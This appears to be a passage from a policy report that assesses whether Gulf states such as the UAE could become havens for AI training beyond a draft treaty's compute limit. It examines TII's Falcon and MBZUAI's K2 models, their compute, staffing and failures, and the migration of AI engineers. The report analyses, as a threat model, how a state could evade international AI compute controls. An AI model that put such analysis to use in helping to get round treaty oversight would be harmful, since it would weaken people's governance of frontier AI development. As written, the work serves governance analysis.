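TII began in 2020 without an AI centre. TII's *Abu Dhabi unveils a pioneering global center for advanced technology research* (2020) lists seven research centres, on subjects such as cryptography, robotics and quantum research. Teams of foreign scientists arrived within two months of its first board meeting. By 2022 TII had an AI group, but it specialised in telecoms. A recruitment notice that the IEEE Information Theory Society ran for TII that year described research on 5G networks. It listed as an achievement the group's hiring of the first Emirati with a doctorate in AI for wireless communication, which suggests there were few local specialists.

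TII got its language-model expertise through a contract with LightOn. In December 2021 the two agreed to build a platform for large models, using what TII (2021) called LightOn's "know-how in large language models". Their first product was Noor, an Arabic model with 10 billion parameters. TII's *Technology Innovation Institute Announces Launch of NOOR* (2022) presented it as the largest of its kind. Noor gave the team practice before it attempted a model 18 times larger.

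### Falcon 40B and Falcon 180B

The team started writing software for Falcon in August 2022 and began training that December, according to *The Falcon Series of Open Language Models* (Almazrouei, Alobeidli and colleagues, 2023). TII released the two smaller models in May 2023 and the largest in September, according to noze's company blog post *Falcon*.

| Model | Release | Training text (tokens) | Chips | Training compute (FLOP) |
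|---|---|---|---|---|
| Falcon 7B | May 2023 | 1.5 trillion | 384 A100s | 6.3 × 10^22 |
| Falcon 40B | May 2023 | 1 trillion | 384 A100s | 2.4 × 10^23 |
| Falcon 180B | September 2023 | 3.5 trillion | up to 4,096 A100s | 3.8 × 10^24 |

The last column uses the rule of thumb for pretraining. For Falcon 180B, 6 × 180 billion parameters × 3.5 trillion tokens is 3.8 × 10^24 operations. The team's own figure of 43,500 petaflop-days comes to the same amount, since a petaflop-day is 8.64 × 10^19 operations. That is nearly four times the MIRI draft's limit, and slightly more than DeepSeek used for DeepSeek-V3 over a year later. Under the assumptions of the earlier hardware comparison, repeating the run today would take about 1,500 H100s, worth about $47 million, for 90 days.

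Before the main runs, the team tested its choices on models of 1 and 3 billion parameters, training them on 32 to 64 A100s for between a night and a few days. The larger of these used about 10^21 FLOP, a tenth of what the MIRI draft would allow without permission. The team first measured how much scores on more than 50 tests varied between repeated runs, then kept 11 tests that gave steady results, much as the best human experts in TasteVal did.

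The next problem was finding enough text. By the scaling rules of the time, a model of Falcon 180B's size needed at least 3.5 trillion tokens, twice the largest amount any developer had reported using. Most developers mixed web pages with selected sources such as books and papers. Penedo, Malartic and colleagues (2023), in *The RefinedWeb Dataset for Falcon LLM*, instead relied on CommonCrawl, a public archive of web pages. Their software removed pages that were not in English, then spam, then duplicates, discarding nearly 90% of the documents and leaving 5 trillion tokens. Small models trained on this text alone did better than models trained on The Pile, a widely used collection that includes many selected sources. Falcon's final training mix was mostly this web text, with some selected sources added.

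TII rented the chips from AWS, Amazon's cloud service. To save money, it chose the version of the A100 with 40 gigabytes of memory, on a network that gave each chip a quarter of the bandwidth of the best clusters. The usual open-source method of splitting a model did not scale well on this equipment, so the team wrote its own training software, Gigatron. AWS did not show customers how its servers were connected, so Gigatron measured the connection speed between every pair of servers and placed the parts of the model that exchange the most data close together. It also divided the optimizer's data among the copies of the model, which cut the memory needed for each copy of Falcon 180B from 3,600 gigabytes to 765. The slow network reduced training speed only slightly.

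A haven might also have to use second-rate equipment, and it would need engineers who could do this kind of work. But it could not count on renting servers from Amazon, as TII did. Amazon is an American company, so the United States could order it to cut off a customer wherever the servers were.

Falcon 40B took two months to train, according to Microsoft Azure's *tiiuae-falcon-40b*. That implies its chips sustained almost 40% of their rated speed. At the same efficiency, Falcon 180B would have needed about three months on the full cluster. This fits Almazrouei and colleagues' statement that training of the whole series finished in the first half of 2023.

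Renting also made faulty machines harder to track. AWS assigned a new, anonymous set of servers at every restart, so the team couldn't keep a list of faulty ones. Most hardware failures came from corrupted memory in the A100s, which did not always produce an error code. The team ran large matrix multiplications on the chips at each start-up to expose bad ones, and during training it checked the data passing between chips for "not a number" results. Almazrouei and colleagues also report nine sudden jumps in the loss during the 40B and 180B runs. After each one, the team returned to a checkpoint from before the jump and skipped the next billion tokens. In hindsight, the team thought its learning rates had probably been too high, but it accepted this because recovery was easy.

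### How good the models were

Falcon 40B topped the Open LLM Leaderboard, Hugging Face's ranking of open models, within a week of its launch, according to TII's *Falcon 40B*. AWS's *Falcon 40B foundation model from TII available on SageMaker JumpStart* (2023) also puts it first in June. But the ranking excluded closed models such as GPT-4, and the lead was short-lived. Almazrouei and colleagues found that the 34-billion-parameter version of Meta's LLaMA 2, trained with about 70% more compute than Falcon 40B, did slightly better on common-sense tests.

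The Falcon team called Falcon 180B one of the three best language models in the world, alongside GPT-4 and Google's PaLM 2 Large. It averaged 77.1% on a set of language tests, against 77.5% for PaLM 2 Large. On MMLU, an exam covering dozens of academic subjects, it scored 70.6%, close to GPT-3.5's 70.0% but far below GPT-4's 86.5%. The team ran the Falcon tests itself, and found that changing the layout of a question could move the model's score by 10 to 20 points. Ranking it in the top three was therefore generous, but matching GPT-3.5 was a remarkable result for an institute that had signed its first language-model contract 21 months earlier.

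Falcon 180B was also closer to the frontier in compute than most later newcomers have been. Almazrouei and colleagues estimated from leaked figures that GPT-4 had used four to five times as much, a far smaller gap than DeepSeek or Moonshot faced later. A similar position today, with a fifth of GPT-6 Astra's compute, would take about 2 × 10^26 FLOP. That is some 50 times what Falcon 180B used, so Falcon is weak evidence about frontier-scale runs today.

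### The engineers from LightOn

TII describes Falcon 40B as "home-grown", but five of the nine people who wrote the RefinedWeb paper gave LightOn as their affiliation. The longer paper on the whole series, from November 2023, lists all 14 authors under TII's name. Its appendix on individual contributions credits three people with pretraining, all of whom were among the five from LightOn. Two of those three also wrote the training software.

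| Engineer from LightOn | Credited work on Falcon | After TII |
|---|---|---|
| Baptiste Pannier | Training software, pretraining, hardware checks | Hugging Face, then chief technology officer of Adaptive ML |
| Julien Launay | Pretraining, hardware checks, shared leadership of the project | Hugging Face, then chief executive of Adaptive ML |
| Daniel Hesslow | Training software, pretraining, hardware checks | Hugging Face, then research scientist at Adaptive ML |
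| Alessandro Cappelli | Web data and selected data | Research scientist at Adaptive ML |
| Guilherme Penedo | Web data, infrastructure | Hugging Face, then co-founder of Macrodata |

TII's own researchers also did substantial work. Ebtesam Almazrouei and Mérouane Debbah led the project with Launay, and the RefinedWeb paper lists four TII researchers, some of whom worked on data quality, fine-tuning and evaluation. But if the three people from LightOn had left in January 2023, nobody else in the credits would have had the job of keeping the training run going.

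None of the three had come from a leading American laboratory. Kahn (2024) reports in *Team behind popular Falcon AI models unveils new startup with $20 million* that Launay and Hesslow had worked together at an AI hardware startup in Paris. They had some relevant experience from co-writing a 2022 study that compared language model designs, and the partnership had completed one model, Noor. A haven could look for people like them outside David Luan's 150 leaders. The team was also small, with 14 authors, which supports the earlier estimate of 15 or 20 people for a run near the treaty limit.

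Almazrouei and colleagues also thank AWS staff, including the engineer Olivier Cruchant, for support that let them scale up to 4,096 chips.

### Where the team went

French Tech Journal's *Seed Of The Week* reports that several of the LightOn group joined Hugging Face's Amsterdam office in the summer of 2023, before TII released Falcon 180B in September. That autumn the group left Hugging Face to start Adaptive ML, which helps companies adapt language models to their own needs. Four of its six founders appear in the table above. The fifth, Axel Marmet, had also worked at LightOn and on Falcon, and the sixth was Cruchant, the engineer from AWS. The startup announced $20 million of funding in March 2024, when it had nine employees and offices in Paris and New York.

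Penedo spent about three years at Hugging Face, where he helped build FineWeb, a much larger successor to RefinedWeb that many open models have since used. In 2026 he left to co-found Macrodata, which prepares data for training robots, according to Air Street Press' *Macrodata* (2026), a post by one of the company's investors. Penedo lists the UAE among the four countries he has lived in and gives Paris as his home.

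All five LightOn engineers on the RefinedWeb paper ended up working in Europe or the United States. Some of the main paper's other nine authors may have stayed at TII longer. Nothing suggests that the five left in a dispute. They had done the work that LightOn's agreement with TII required, and Falcon had made them well known enough to raise money.

### Smaller models since 2023

TII continued the Falcon series without them, but no later model has come near 180 billion parameters. AcademicJobs' *UAE's TII Falcon AI Models Challenge Big Tech Dominance with Open-Source Innovation*, an article of uneven quality on a recruitment site, lists the main releases. Falcon 2 had 11 billion parameters and could interpret images. Falcon Mamba had 7 billion, and the series has since included Falcon 3 and a version for small devices.

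The Falcon-H1 family, with up to 34 billion parameters, combines two designs, the transformer and Mamba. A transformer compares each token with all the earlier ones, so the computation grows quickly as texts get longer. Mamba, which is newer, carries a running summary of fixed size from one token to the next. This takes less memory but can lose details that a direct comparison would find. According to Middle East AI News' *TII unveils new Falcon models; SDAIA building 480MW data centre* (2026), TII used the combination in January 2026 in Falcon-H1 Arabic, which can take in 256,000 tokens at once, and in Falcon H1R 7B, a small model for mathematics, code and reasoning.

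The most recent releases are even more specialised. In October 2026 TII launched three models, according to Al Bayan's *معهد الابتكار التكنولوجي يطلق "فالكون إماراتي" ونماذج ذكاء اصطناعي عربية* (2026). One of them, Falcon-Emirati, is for the Arabic spoken in the UAE. In September the emirate's AI university, MBZUAI, released models that Combs (2026), in *UAE's AI university introduces world's largest 'fully open' models*, reported as the largest published together with their data and code.

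TII says it keeps its models small for efficiency. Its chief executive, Najwa Aaraj, told AcademicJobs, "Efficiency is critical for real-world deployment, scalability, and sustainability," and Middle East AI News reported that the selling points of Falcon H1R were speed, lower energy use and wider access. These are real advantages. Running Falcon 180B typically took eight 80-gigabyte A100 GPUs, whereas Falcon 7B could run on a laptop. Building a very large model also makes less sense when companies such as Meta and DeepSeek give theirs away.

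Losing the people who had trained Falcon 180B may also have mattered, though the timing fits the other explanations equally well. The shrinking parameter counts don't prove that TII lost the ability to do large runs, because a small model can take a lot of compute if it is trained on enough tokens. A 34-billion-parameter model would need about 18.5 trillion tokens to match Falcon 180B's 3.8 × 10^24 FLOP, not far above the 15.5 trillion that Moonshot used for Kimi K2.

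TII later lost its place in the rankings. In 2023 its team could plausibly call Falcon 180B the best open model in the world, but by August 2026 the Korean startup Motif was the highest-ranked developer outside the United States and China.

### Hiring a team and keeping it

The Falcon models show that a government with money but little local expertise can get a large model quickly. TII released Falcon 40B 17 months after its agreement with LightOn, and Falcon 180B after 21 months. DeepSeek and Moonshot took about as long to produce a competitive model, and TII did it without a cluster of its own. By contracting with a company, TII also got people who already knew how to work together, which it would not have got by hiring one person at a time.

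How much their departure would have hurt a haven depends on what it wanted. A haven that needed only one model could let the engineers go after the training run, as TII in effect did. But to overtake the members, it would need a series of increasingly large runs, and it would have to keep the engineers who had learned from earlier failures.

TII found replacements. Jingwei Zuo, who now leads its Falcon team, finished a doctorate at the University of Paris-Saclay in 2022 and works on everything from model design to large-scale training, according to NVIDIA's *Jingwei Zuo*. But TII was hiring in an open market, for legal work that its researchers could publish under their own names. The LightOn engineers could take a job in Abu Dhabi, put Falcon on their CVs and move to Amsterdam or New York. Engineers who had done forbidden training in a haven might be unable to get jobs elsewhere, which would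 make some of them stay but deter many others from coming.

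## What has MBZUAI built, and where do its engineers work?

TII hired its model builders on contract and lost them within months of releasing Falcon 40B. Abu Dhabi's other main developer of language models, the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence (MBZUAI), has kept a core team together through three generations of large models. A haven would prefer MBZUAI's record, but the university runs part of the work from California.

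### A university for one subject

Abu Dhabi's government founded MBZUAI in 2019 as a graduate university that taught only AI. It recruited its president, Eric Xing, from Carnegie Mellon University in Pittsburgh, where he was a professor of computer science. Xing had also founded Petuum, an American AI company whose engineers later helped train MBZUAI's first large model. The university now takes undergraduates too. The targets on its careers page would triple its staff and more than double its student numbers by 2030.

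| Group | 2026 | Target for 2030 |
|---|---|---|
| Faculty | 144 | 360 |
| Postdocs and research support | 271 | 1,140 |
| Administrative staff | 371 | 917 |
| PhD students | 353 | 750 |
| Master's students | 304 | 500 |
| Undergraduates | 249 | 1,000 |

Postdocs and research support staff, the group most likely to include model engineers, would grow fastest, by 869 people in four years. If Luan is right that the worldwide pool is at most 1,000 people, nearly all of these recruits would have to learn large-scale training on the job.

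The students are a slower source of engineers. Someone who starts a doctorate in 2026 will probably finish around 2030, and can then take a job in Paris or New York, as the LightOn engineers did. A university could still help a haven replace engineers who leave, if enough experienced staff stayed to teach the newcomers.

### One institute, three cities

MBZUAI launched its Institute of Foundation Models (IFM), which builds its large models, in May 2025 at the Computer History Museum in Mountain View, California (MBZUAI 2025). The institute combined a new lab in nearby Sunnyvale with previously announced labs in Paris and Abu Dhabi. IFM's invitation to the launch, *MBZUAI Institute of Foundation Models Silicon Valley Lab*, described the Sunnyvale lab as a US base of operations for researchers working on large models.

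The institute is officially based in Abu Dhabi. IFM's *About the Institute of Foundation Models* gives the city as its headquarters and describes the other two sites as research hubs. Press reports also place it there. Asharq Al-Awsat's *Abu Dhabi AI Institute Releases Fully Open-Source Models With Training Data, Code* (2026), which draws on a Reuters interview with Xing, describes IFM simply as Abu Dhabi-based.

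### From K2 to Jais 3

MBZUAI's main models are called K2 and are unrelated to Moonshot's Kimi K2. The first, K2 65B, came out in 2024. Liu and colleagues trained it on 480 A100s that Nvidia hosted and maintained in its own cloud, and kept four spare servers to replace any of the 60 in use that failed. The run took about 5.5 × 10^23 FLOP by the rule of thumb, roughly half the MIRI draft's limit. The model matched Llama 2 70B on standard tests with about 35% less compute.

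The next model, K2-V2, came out in December 2025, with 70 billion parameters and 12.25 trillion tokens of pretraining text. The developers do not give the number of chips, but the layout in *K2-V2* (2025) implies 3,200 H200s. Each training step used 1,200 pieces of text, and each copy of the model processed three of them, so there were 400 copies, each running on eight chips. MBZUAI later built a reasoning model, K2 Think V2, on top of K2-V2.

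K2 Horizon, a set of six models, followed in September 2026. The smallest has 0.9 billion parameters and can run on a watch. The flagship has 375 billion, of which about 23.6 billion are active for each token. According to *K2-Horizon* (2026), after pretraining the flagship, the team trained it on another 1.9 trillion tokens of more carefully chosen text while lengthening the passages it could handle. The team then made five copies and used reinforcement learning to specialise each one, for example in web search or office work. Finally, it merged the copies' parameters, which took a few minutes and kept most of the gains, and fine-tuned the result on examples of good answers. All the post-training took about 13 days.

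In November 2026 IFM released Jais 3, a set of models for Arabic speakers, with the American chip company Cerebras and Inception42. Developers had pretrained some earlier Jais models from scratch, the largest with 70 billion parameters. For Jais 3, the team instead continued training the six finished K2 Horizon models on Arabic text. *Jais 3* (2026) reports that this raised their average scores on Arabic tests by 9 to 35 points. Because natural Arabic text is scarce, it made up only about 19% of the training mixture, and the team added a lot of translated and machine-written Arabic.

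A haven could adapt an existing model in the same way. The MIRI draft's cap on further training would allow about 700 billion tokens for a model with as many active parameters as K2 Horizon. A developer could teach a model a good deal with that many tokens, and a haven could ignore the cap.

Cerebras has also contributed methods and people to the K2 models. The K2 Horizon team used rules published by Cerebras researchers to set the batch size and to carry training settings over from small models to large ones. Two of those researchers, Joel Hestness and Daria Soboleva, are listed as contributors to pretraining. The team did the training on Nvidia H200s, and Cerebras is one of the companies that run the finished models for customers.

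### How K2 Horizon ranks

MBZUAI's flagship model, K2 Horizon 375B, scored 47 on Artificial Analysis's Intelligence Index, 30 points above its predecessor, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *MBZUAI's K2 Horizon 375B Leaps 30 Points and Ships Its Weights Free* (2026). The Korean model Motif 3 has the same score. MBZUAI used less than half the pretraining compute it used for K2-V2, so better data and post-training probably explain most of the improvement.

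In IFM's own comparison, the flagship ranks among good open-weight models and behind the best closed ones. IFM's *K2-Horizon-375B-A23B-FP8* uses scores from Artificial Analysis for the other models where possible.

| Test | K2 Horizon 375B | GLM-5.2 (open-weight, Chinese) | GPT-5.6 Luna (OpenAI) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 (command-line work) | 70.2% | 77.9% | 80.9% |
| Toolathlon Verified (using software tools) | 65.3% | 59.9% | 67.5% |
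| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 32.0% | 41.1% | 39.5% |
| CritPt (research physics) | 8.6% | 20.9% | 21.0% |

The flagship is competitive at using tools and weak at hard science. The comparison leaves out Kimi K3, which Moonshot released two months before K2 Horizon, although the K2 Horizon team included Kimi K3 in its safety tests.

The set's dense 32-billion-parameter model did much worse against its rivals. *K2 Horizon 32B GGUF*, IFM's page for one version of it, gives a score of 36.6% on Terminal-Bench 2.1, against 79.8% for Qwen3.8-27B, a smaller model from the Chinese company Alibaba. IFM labelled that release "Stage1", which suggests post-training was unfinished. Even so, the 32B model used about twice as much pretraining compute as the flagship and scored about half as well. A haven with the chips for a large pretraining run would still need people who could do the later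 stages of training well.

### Who trained the models, and where

Each generation of K2 models has credited more people. The paper by Liu and colleagues has 25 authors, K2-V2 has 38 named contributors, and K2 Horizon has 94, some of whom worked only on testing or on software for running the models. The K2 Horizon credits list 23 core contributors to pretraining, 13 of whom handled the learning setup and the infrastructure. These pretraining counts fit the earlier estimate of 15 or 20 people for a run near the treaty limit.

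The core of the team has been stable. Eight people share the credit for K2-V2's training and infrastructure, and seven of them did the same work on K2 Horizon. Four of the seven, Zhengzhong Liu, Bowen Tan, Hongyi Wang and Guowei He, had also worked on K2 65B. They have been able to apply what they learned from one run to the next, as engineers in a haven with frontier ambitions would need to do.

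Judging by their affiliations, few of them started out in Abu Dhabi. The K2 65B paper has 25 authors, of whom 13 gave MBZUAI as an affiliation, five gave only Petuum, and seven gave only American universities. Tan was at Carnegie Mellon, and Wang was at both Carnegie Mellon and Rutgers University in New Jersey.

The credits for the later models do not list anyone's office, so outsiders cannot tell exactly how the work was divided. The best clue is the role of Liu, who goes by Hector. The K2-V2 and K2 Horizon teams credit him and Xing with leading the projects, and MBZUAI (2026) names him as director of the Silicon Valley lab. Xing also runs the university, while Liu appears on the credit lists for data, training and testing. The training was therefore probably directed largely from California, though Liu's role does not show where the other 93 contributors worked.

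The location of the chips is even less clear. K2-V2 and K2 Horizon were trained on the same type of server, and the team describes the servers' processors, memory and network in detail but doesn't say where they were or who owned them. The location matters because the United States has required licences since 2023 to export chips like the H200 to the UAE. If the servers were in the United States, the US government could have stopped the training, as it could have stopped the training of Falcon on Amazon's servers or K2 65B in Nvidia's cloud.

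### Does a lab in California count?

A state that wanted to host forbidden training would need its engineers to be outside the member states' reach. MBZUAI's Sunnyvale lab would have to stop any training above the limit as soon as an American-led agreement took effect. France would probably be a member too. MBZUAI would then have only its Abu Dhabi staff and whoever was willing to join them.

MBZUAI has shown that good engineers will work for an Abu Dhabi employer. Some have done so without living there, and the Sunnyvale lab is mild evidence that others would refuse to move, because MBZUAI would have had less reason to open it if it could bring everyone to Abu Dhabi. MBZUAI says its three offices let it draw on talent from the world's leading AI centres while keeping the development of its models in the UAE. There are other good reasons to have an office in Silicon Valley, such as being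 near Cerebras, which has its headquarters in Sunnyvale.

Still, the Californian staff would be worth more to a haven than strangers with similar CVs, because they know the employer, the code and one another. The 13 people who handled K2 Horizon's learning setup and infrastructure are the small group it would most need to persuade. Their colleagues in Abu Dhabi have worked on the same runs and have presumably learned some of what the Californians know, which they would keep if the lab closed.

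So a haven should count the Abu Dhabi staff as its own and treat the rest as promising recruits. Without the Sunnyvale staff, it would also lose night cover for its training runs, because Sunnyvale is 11 or 12 hours behind Abu Dhabi.

MBZUAI has also made it easier for any haven to do without these engineers. Along with the K2 Horizon models, it published 21.6 terabytes of training data, 380 checkpoints, the logs of 58 training runs and the code for every stage. A new team could follow this complete, recent example of training at two to four times the draft's limit.

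### Three years at about the same size

By the rule of thumb, K2 Horizon's flagship took about 2.1 × 10^24 FLOP to train (6 × 23.6 billion active parameters × 15.1 trillion tokens). The 32B model is dense, meaning that it uses all its parameters for every token, and the team trained it on 21.9 trillion tokens, which took about 4.2 × 10^24 FLOP. The table compares these two runs, K2 Horizon's largest, with Abu Dhabi's earlier runs, which are probably also the largest in the Gulf.

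| Model | Release | Chips | Pretraining compute (FLOP) | Share of the largest known run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Falcon 180B | September 2023 | up to 4,096 A100s | 3.8 × 10^24 | 20 to 25% (GPT-4) |
| K2 65B | 2024 | 480 A100s | 5.5 × 10^23 | at most 4% (GPT-4) |
| K2-V2 | December 2025 | about 3,200 H200s | 5.1 × 10^24 | 1% (Grok 4) |
| K2 Horizon 32B | September 2026 | H200s, number undisclosed | 4.2 × 10^24 | 0.4% (GPT-6 Astra) |
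| K2 Horizon 375B | September 2026 | H200s, number undisclosed | 2.1 × 10^24 | 0.2% (GPT-6 Astra) |

All of these except K2 65B exceed the draft's limit of 10^24, and both K2 Horizon runs are less than one-twentieth of 10^26. The largest is K2-V2, which used about 6.3 × 10^24 in total, including additional training on 2.7 trillion tokens after pretraining. That is 1.7 times Falcon 180B's pretraining compute. Abu Dhabi kept training models of about the same size while the largest known run in the world grew about thirtyfold between GPT-4 and Grok 4.

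The MBZUAI team has learned to do more with a given number of chips than its compute totals suggest. A fifth K2 Horizon model has 36 billion parameters but activates only 4.7 billion of them per token. The team extended the mixture-of-experts design to part of attention, the calculation that combines information from earlier tokens. The model matches the dense 32B model or comes within a few points of it on every test. Its pretraining took about 6 × 10^23 FLOP, a seventh of what the 32B model took. That is under the draft's limit, so a developer in a member state could apply for permission to train such a model legally.

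### Why the runs have not grown

A lack of chips is the simplest explanation. If K2-V2's 3,200 H200s sustained a third of their rated speed, as in the earlier hardware comparison, they would have finished pretraining in about eight weeks. A run of 10^26 FLOP would have taken them three years. Even an excellent team could not train at frontier scale on that cluster.

A lack of money is a weaker explanation, at least for the state. The chips for a 10^26 run cost $1.2 billion, while Abu Dhabi's sovereign wealth funds manage more than a trillion dollars. The university's own budget may be a constraint, and buying the chips requires an export licence.

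The team's choices also kept the runs small. It trained six models instead of one, using about 9 × 10^24 FLOP in total for pretraining and the extra training that followed. A single model given all that compute would have had twice as much as the 32B, and would have taken about 100 days to train if the cluster was the same size as K2-V2's. The team also chose a flagship that activates only a sixteenth of its parameters for each token. A dense model of that size would have taken 3.4 × 10^25 FLOP on the same text, well beyond a cluster of 3,200 chips. These choices suit a university that wants researchers to study its models and people to run them on phones. They also suit a developer short of chips, so it is hard to tell how much a shortage influenced them.

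Skill is the hardest to judge, because this team has never had a bigger cluster. Its record at the present scale is good but not flawless. During the flagship run, engineers or their software went back to an earlier checkpoint 40 times, usually because the loss had suddenly jumped. Moonshot reported no loss spikes when it pretrained Kimi K2 on a similar amount of text. The MBZUAI team suspects that its spikes continued late in training because it held the learning rate at its peak until the end, which it had not done with K2-V2.

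The team lets software restart a failing training run, but an engineer decides how far back to go when the restarts keep failing. Near step 199,555 of one run, the loss jumped from about 0.9 to about 18. A monitoring program restarted the run from a checkpoint some 50 steps earlier, but the loss jumped again in almost the same place on most attempts until the engineers went back to step 196,000. The trouble then reappeared about a thousand steps past the first failure. The software restarted the run from one checkpoint more than forty times before a restart from a slightly earlier one, at step 200,000, succeeded. The team had deliberately set no limit on restarts, so that an engineer who saw repeated failures at one point would suspect the checkpoint itself.

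A larger run needs more of that kind of judgement. At Llama 3's failure rate, a hardware fault would occur about every 16 hours on 3,200 chips and every 76 minutes on 40,000. Forty fruitless restarts would also waste far more computing time on the larger cluster. The team built its own training software and used it for all of K2 Horizon, after relying on Nvidia's for K2-V2's pretraining, so it could probably adapt to several times as many chips. There is no public evidence that it could handle ten times as many.

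Of the four explanations, the shortage of chips accounts for the most, and the decision to train six models accounts for a factor of about two. Skill could not have been the limit so far. It would start to look like the limit if Abu Dhabi gave the institute tens of thousands of chips and its next large run still used only a few times 10^24 FLOP.

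## Would frontier engineers move to a haven?

Tens of thousands of chips would do little for Abu Dhabi or any other haven without engineers willing to work there. Migration statistics make the Gulf look very attractive to AI workers, but most of the people counted have probably never worked on a large training run. The war that began in February 2026 has also made it harder to recruit people to the region.

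### What the migration figures count

The *AI Index Report 2026* (Stanford HAI, 2026), an annual survey of the AI field, ranked the United Arab Emirates second for net AI talent migration, behind Luxembourg. The UAE gained 4.40 more AI workers than it lost for every 10,000 LinkedIn members in the country, compared with 1.22 for the United States. Press articles such as Jassem's *UAE is magnet for AI professionals as countries compete for skilled workers* (2026) reported the ranking in mid-2026, but the moves took place in 2025, before the war.

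LinkedIn members enter their own skills, employers and locations. Because the score is divided by membership, a modest inflow can lift a small country to the top, as it did Luxembourg. A score of 4.40 means 440 people per million members, and those people could include a data analyst at a Dubai bank as well as a model engineer. Another chart in the Stanford report appears to give the UAE 6.52 for the same year, though it also ranks the country second.

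According to the Boston Consulting Group's *Global Mobility Has Slowed, but the Race for AI Talent Has Not* (2026), about 315,000 AI workers moved to another country in 2025, and the UAE was close to replacing Britain as their second most popular destination. BCG counts anyone who lists at least one of 14 skills as an AI worker. Those skills include data science and Apache Hadoop, a program from 2006 for processing large datasets. David Luan's pool of people with frontier experience, at most 1,000, is equal to about 0.3% of the number who moved.

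Ordinary migration would bring a haven very few frontier engineers. UNLEASH (2024) reported BCG's finding that 2.2% of AI workers had moved abroad in a year, compared with 1.2% of all highly skilled workers. At the 2.2% rate, about 22 of Luan's 1,000 would move abroad each year. The UAE attracted about 6% of graduates who moved in 2025. If it got the same share of those 22, it would gain one or two people a year.

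The Gulf ranks lower in narrower counts. Stanford HAI also publishes figures from the data company Zeki, which counts people outside China who have produced AI research, datasets or models.

| Country | Net AI migration in 2025, per 10,000 LinkedIn members | AI authors and inventors, 2025 | Authors and inventors per 100,000 inhabitants |
|---|---|---|---|
| UAE | 4.40 | 3,090 | 28 |
| Saudi Arabia | 1.77 | 3,430 | 22 or fewer |
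| Switzerland | 1.72 | 9,980 | 110 |
| Singapore | 1.36 | 6,610 | 110 |
| United States | 1.22 | 220,520 | 65 |

AI workers' share of the UAE's LinkedIn members more than doubled from a low base between 2019 and 2025, but the country was still outside the top 15 on that measure.

Carnegie Endowment's *Who's Ahead in the Global AI Talent Race?* looks at a more select group, researchers with papers accepted in 2025 by NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. Of more than 10,000 sampled, 41% worked in China and 34% in the United States. Among those with a first degree from China, 69% worked there, up from 57% in 2022. The equivalent figure for the United States was 89%. Even this group is a poor stand-in for frontier engineers, whose employers publish little about how they train their models. But if frontier engineers are similar, most will stay in the country where they studied unless something unusual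 makes them leave.

### Saudi Arabia, Switzerland and Singapore

Saudi Arabia launched its national AI company, Humain, in May 2025 as a subsidiary of its sovereign wealth fund. *Gulf States Retain Advantages in the AI Race Despite War* (Alexander, 2026) reports that Humain took over the Arabic language model ALLaM from the state data agency and later merged with the AI arm of the national oil company, Aramco. Humain therefore got at least some of its engineers from other Saudi organisations, which enlarged its team without adding engineers to the country.

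King Abdullah University of Science and Technology (KAUST) has recruited abroad for longer. Its best-known AI hire is Jürgen Schmidhuber, a German computer scientist who helped invent an influential type of neural network. He joined in 2021 but kept his post at a research institute in Lugano, Switzerland. KAUST has since set up an AI institute with the American company Cisco and a centre for generative AI, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *How the Middle East's Universities are Engineering a Talent Ecosystem*. Professors can train future engineers, but few have run a cluster of thousands of chips.

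Switzerland has three times as many AI authors and inventors as the UAE, and its universities have trained a model at about the same scale. In September 2025, the federal institutes in Zurich and Lausanne released Apertus, a 70-billion-parameter model trained on 15 trillion tokens. By the rule of thumb, that training took about 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP, slightly more than MBZUAI's pretraining of K2-V2. Singapore has fewer people, but the Carnegie Endowment ranks two of its universities among the world's top 20 institutions for elite AI researchers.

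Both countries would find it easier to staff a training run than the Gulf would, but they are less likely to become havens. They depend heavily on trade with the countries that would lead an agreement, so they would have strong reasons to join it. A state willing to stay outside the agreement and face sanctions would probably be a less appealing place to live.

### What draws researchers

*Skilled and Mobile* (Zwetsloot, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) surveyed 524 researchers whose papers had been accepted by NeurIPS or another leading conference. The United States was the most popular destination, followed by Britain, Canada, Switzerland and France. Respondents most often cited professional opportunities as a reason for choosing a country, then lifestyle and culture, the political climate, and personal relationships. The survey predates ChatGPT and Abu Dhabi's first language models, and it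 recorded stated intentions rather than actual moves.

Pay has risen sharply since then. Reuters reported in May 2025 that top researchers at OpenAI regularly received more than $10 million a year. That summer Meta offered much more to recruit for a new laboratory. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said Meta had offered his staff signing bonuses of $100 million and that none of his best people had accepted. Within weeks several OpenAI researchers had joined Meta, including Shengjia Zhao, who had helped create ChatGPT and became the new laboratory's chief scientist.

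Other candidates turned Meta down, at least at first. According to The New York Times, Matt Deitke, a 24-year-old researcher, refused about $125 million over four years, then accepted when Meta doubled the offer. Meta also approached more than a dozen people at Thinking Machines Lab, a startup founded by former OpenAI staff. Mira Murati, the startup's chief executive, told Wired that nobody had accepted. One of her co-founders, Andrew Tulloch, reportedly refused a package worth up to $1.5 billion over at least six years, a figure that Meta disputed. He joined Meta that October.

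Altman and Murati had good reason to play down departures, and the press learned of only some of the offers. Still, large sums clearly persuaded some people to change employers, and a first refusal was not always final. But most of these people were choosing between employers in the same country, often in the same region, so their choices are weak evidence of how much someone would have to be paid to move their family to Abu Dhabi or Riyadh.

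Low taxes would help a Gulf haven attract engineers. The UAE has no personal income tax, whereas the top combined rate in California is above 50%. A foreign researcher who moved from California to the UAE would therefore keep about twice as much of a $10 million salary. American citizens would gain much less, because the United States taxes them wherever they live.

Noam Brown, who works on reasoning models at OpenAI, told Reuters that he joined the company in 2023 because it would put people and computing power behind his research, though it had not made him the best financial offer. Abu Dhabi has far less computing power per person. MBZUAI, a university there, trained K2-V2 on about 3,200 chips and named 38 contributors, or about 84 chips each. OpenAI used more than 100,000 chips for GPT-6 Astra, which would be 500 or more per person if its pretraining team is about the size of Google's.

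Good engineers want to work with other good engineers, so the first few are the hardest to hire. A haven can avoid this problem by hiring a whole team at once, as TII did through LightOn, but this can be expensive. In July 2025, Google agreed to pay $2.4 billion to license technology from Windsurf, a maker of AI coding tools, and hired key Windsurf staff in the same deal.

**Freedom to publish.** TII and MBZUAI let their engineers publish, which the leading companies now rarely do for their largest models. A haven that wanted to overtake the members would have reason to be as secretive as those companies, and its engineers might not want their names on a paper that described a forbidden run.

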